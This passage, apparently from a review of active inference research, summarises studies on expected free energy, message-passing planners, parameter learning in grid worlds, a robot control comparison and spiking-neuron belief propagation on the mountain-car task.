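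Sophisticated inference plans over future beliefs, but it also has an information bonus, and it was not tested in the three grid worlds. The tests therefore show that a novelty bonus can make up for a policy that ignores future observations. They do not show that an agent that can plan over those observations needs the bonus, or how the two approaches compare in computing time.

### Unknown models, robots and spiking neurons

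A later paper, *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (Waldeck, 2026), removes the need for a list of possible worlds. Its agent must learn how its sensors and actions work, so it keeps a running count of which observation or state follows which situation. The usual shortcut for updating such counts treats them as independent of the imagined observations, which makes the expected information gain exactly zero. Waldeck instead gives each future step its own copy of the unknown parameters, fixed at the agent's current belief. In two grid worlds, this planner learned the safe route and reached the goal in every episode, while message-passing planners without the information terms stopped learning or took risky routes.

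*Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) replaces the epistemic priors with a constraint on the agent's beliefs. The objective can then remain the standard one for belief propagation.

*Message passing-based inference in an autoregressive active inference agent* (Kouw, Nisslbeck and Nuijten, 2025) simulates a continuously moving robot that has to learn how it responds to its controls. The paper compares a planner based on expected free energy with a controller that used the same learning model but whose only objective was to reduce the distance to the target. The controller used full power throughout and arrived sooner, but had trouble stopping on the target. The planner began with small movements and arrived later, but ended closer to the target because by then it had a better model of the robot's motion. However, the planner inserts the expected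 free energy into the message passing as a separately derived message, so its behaviour does not come from minimising a single free energy.

Adamiat, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, carried out part of the message passing with simulated spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses as brain cells do. Their controller solved the mountain-car problem, in which a weak car has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the other. The experiment shows that spiking neurons can support planning by inference. It does not show whether they can produce the search for information seen in the grid worlds, because the model contains preferred observations but no epistemic priors.
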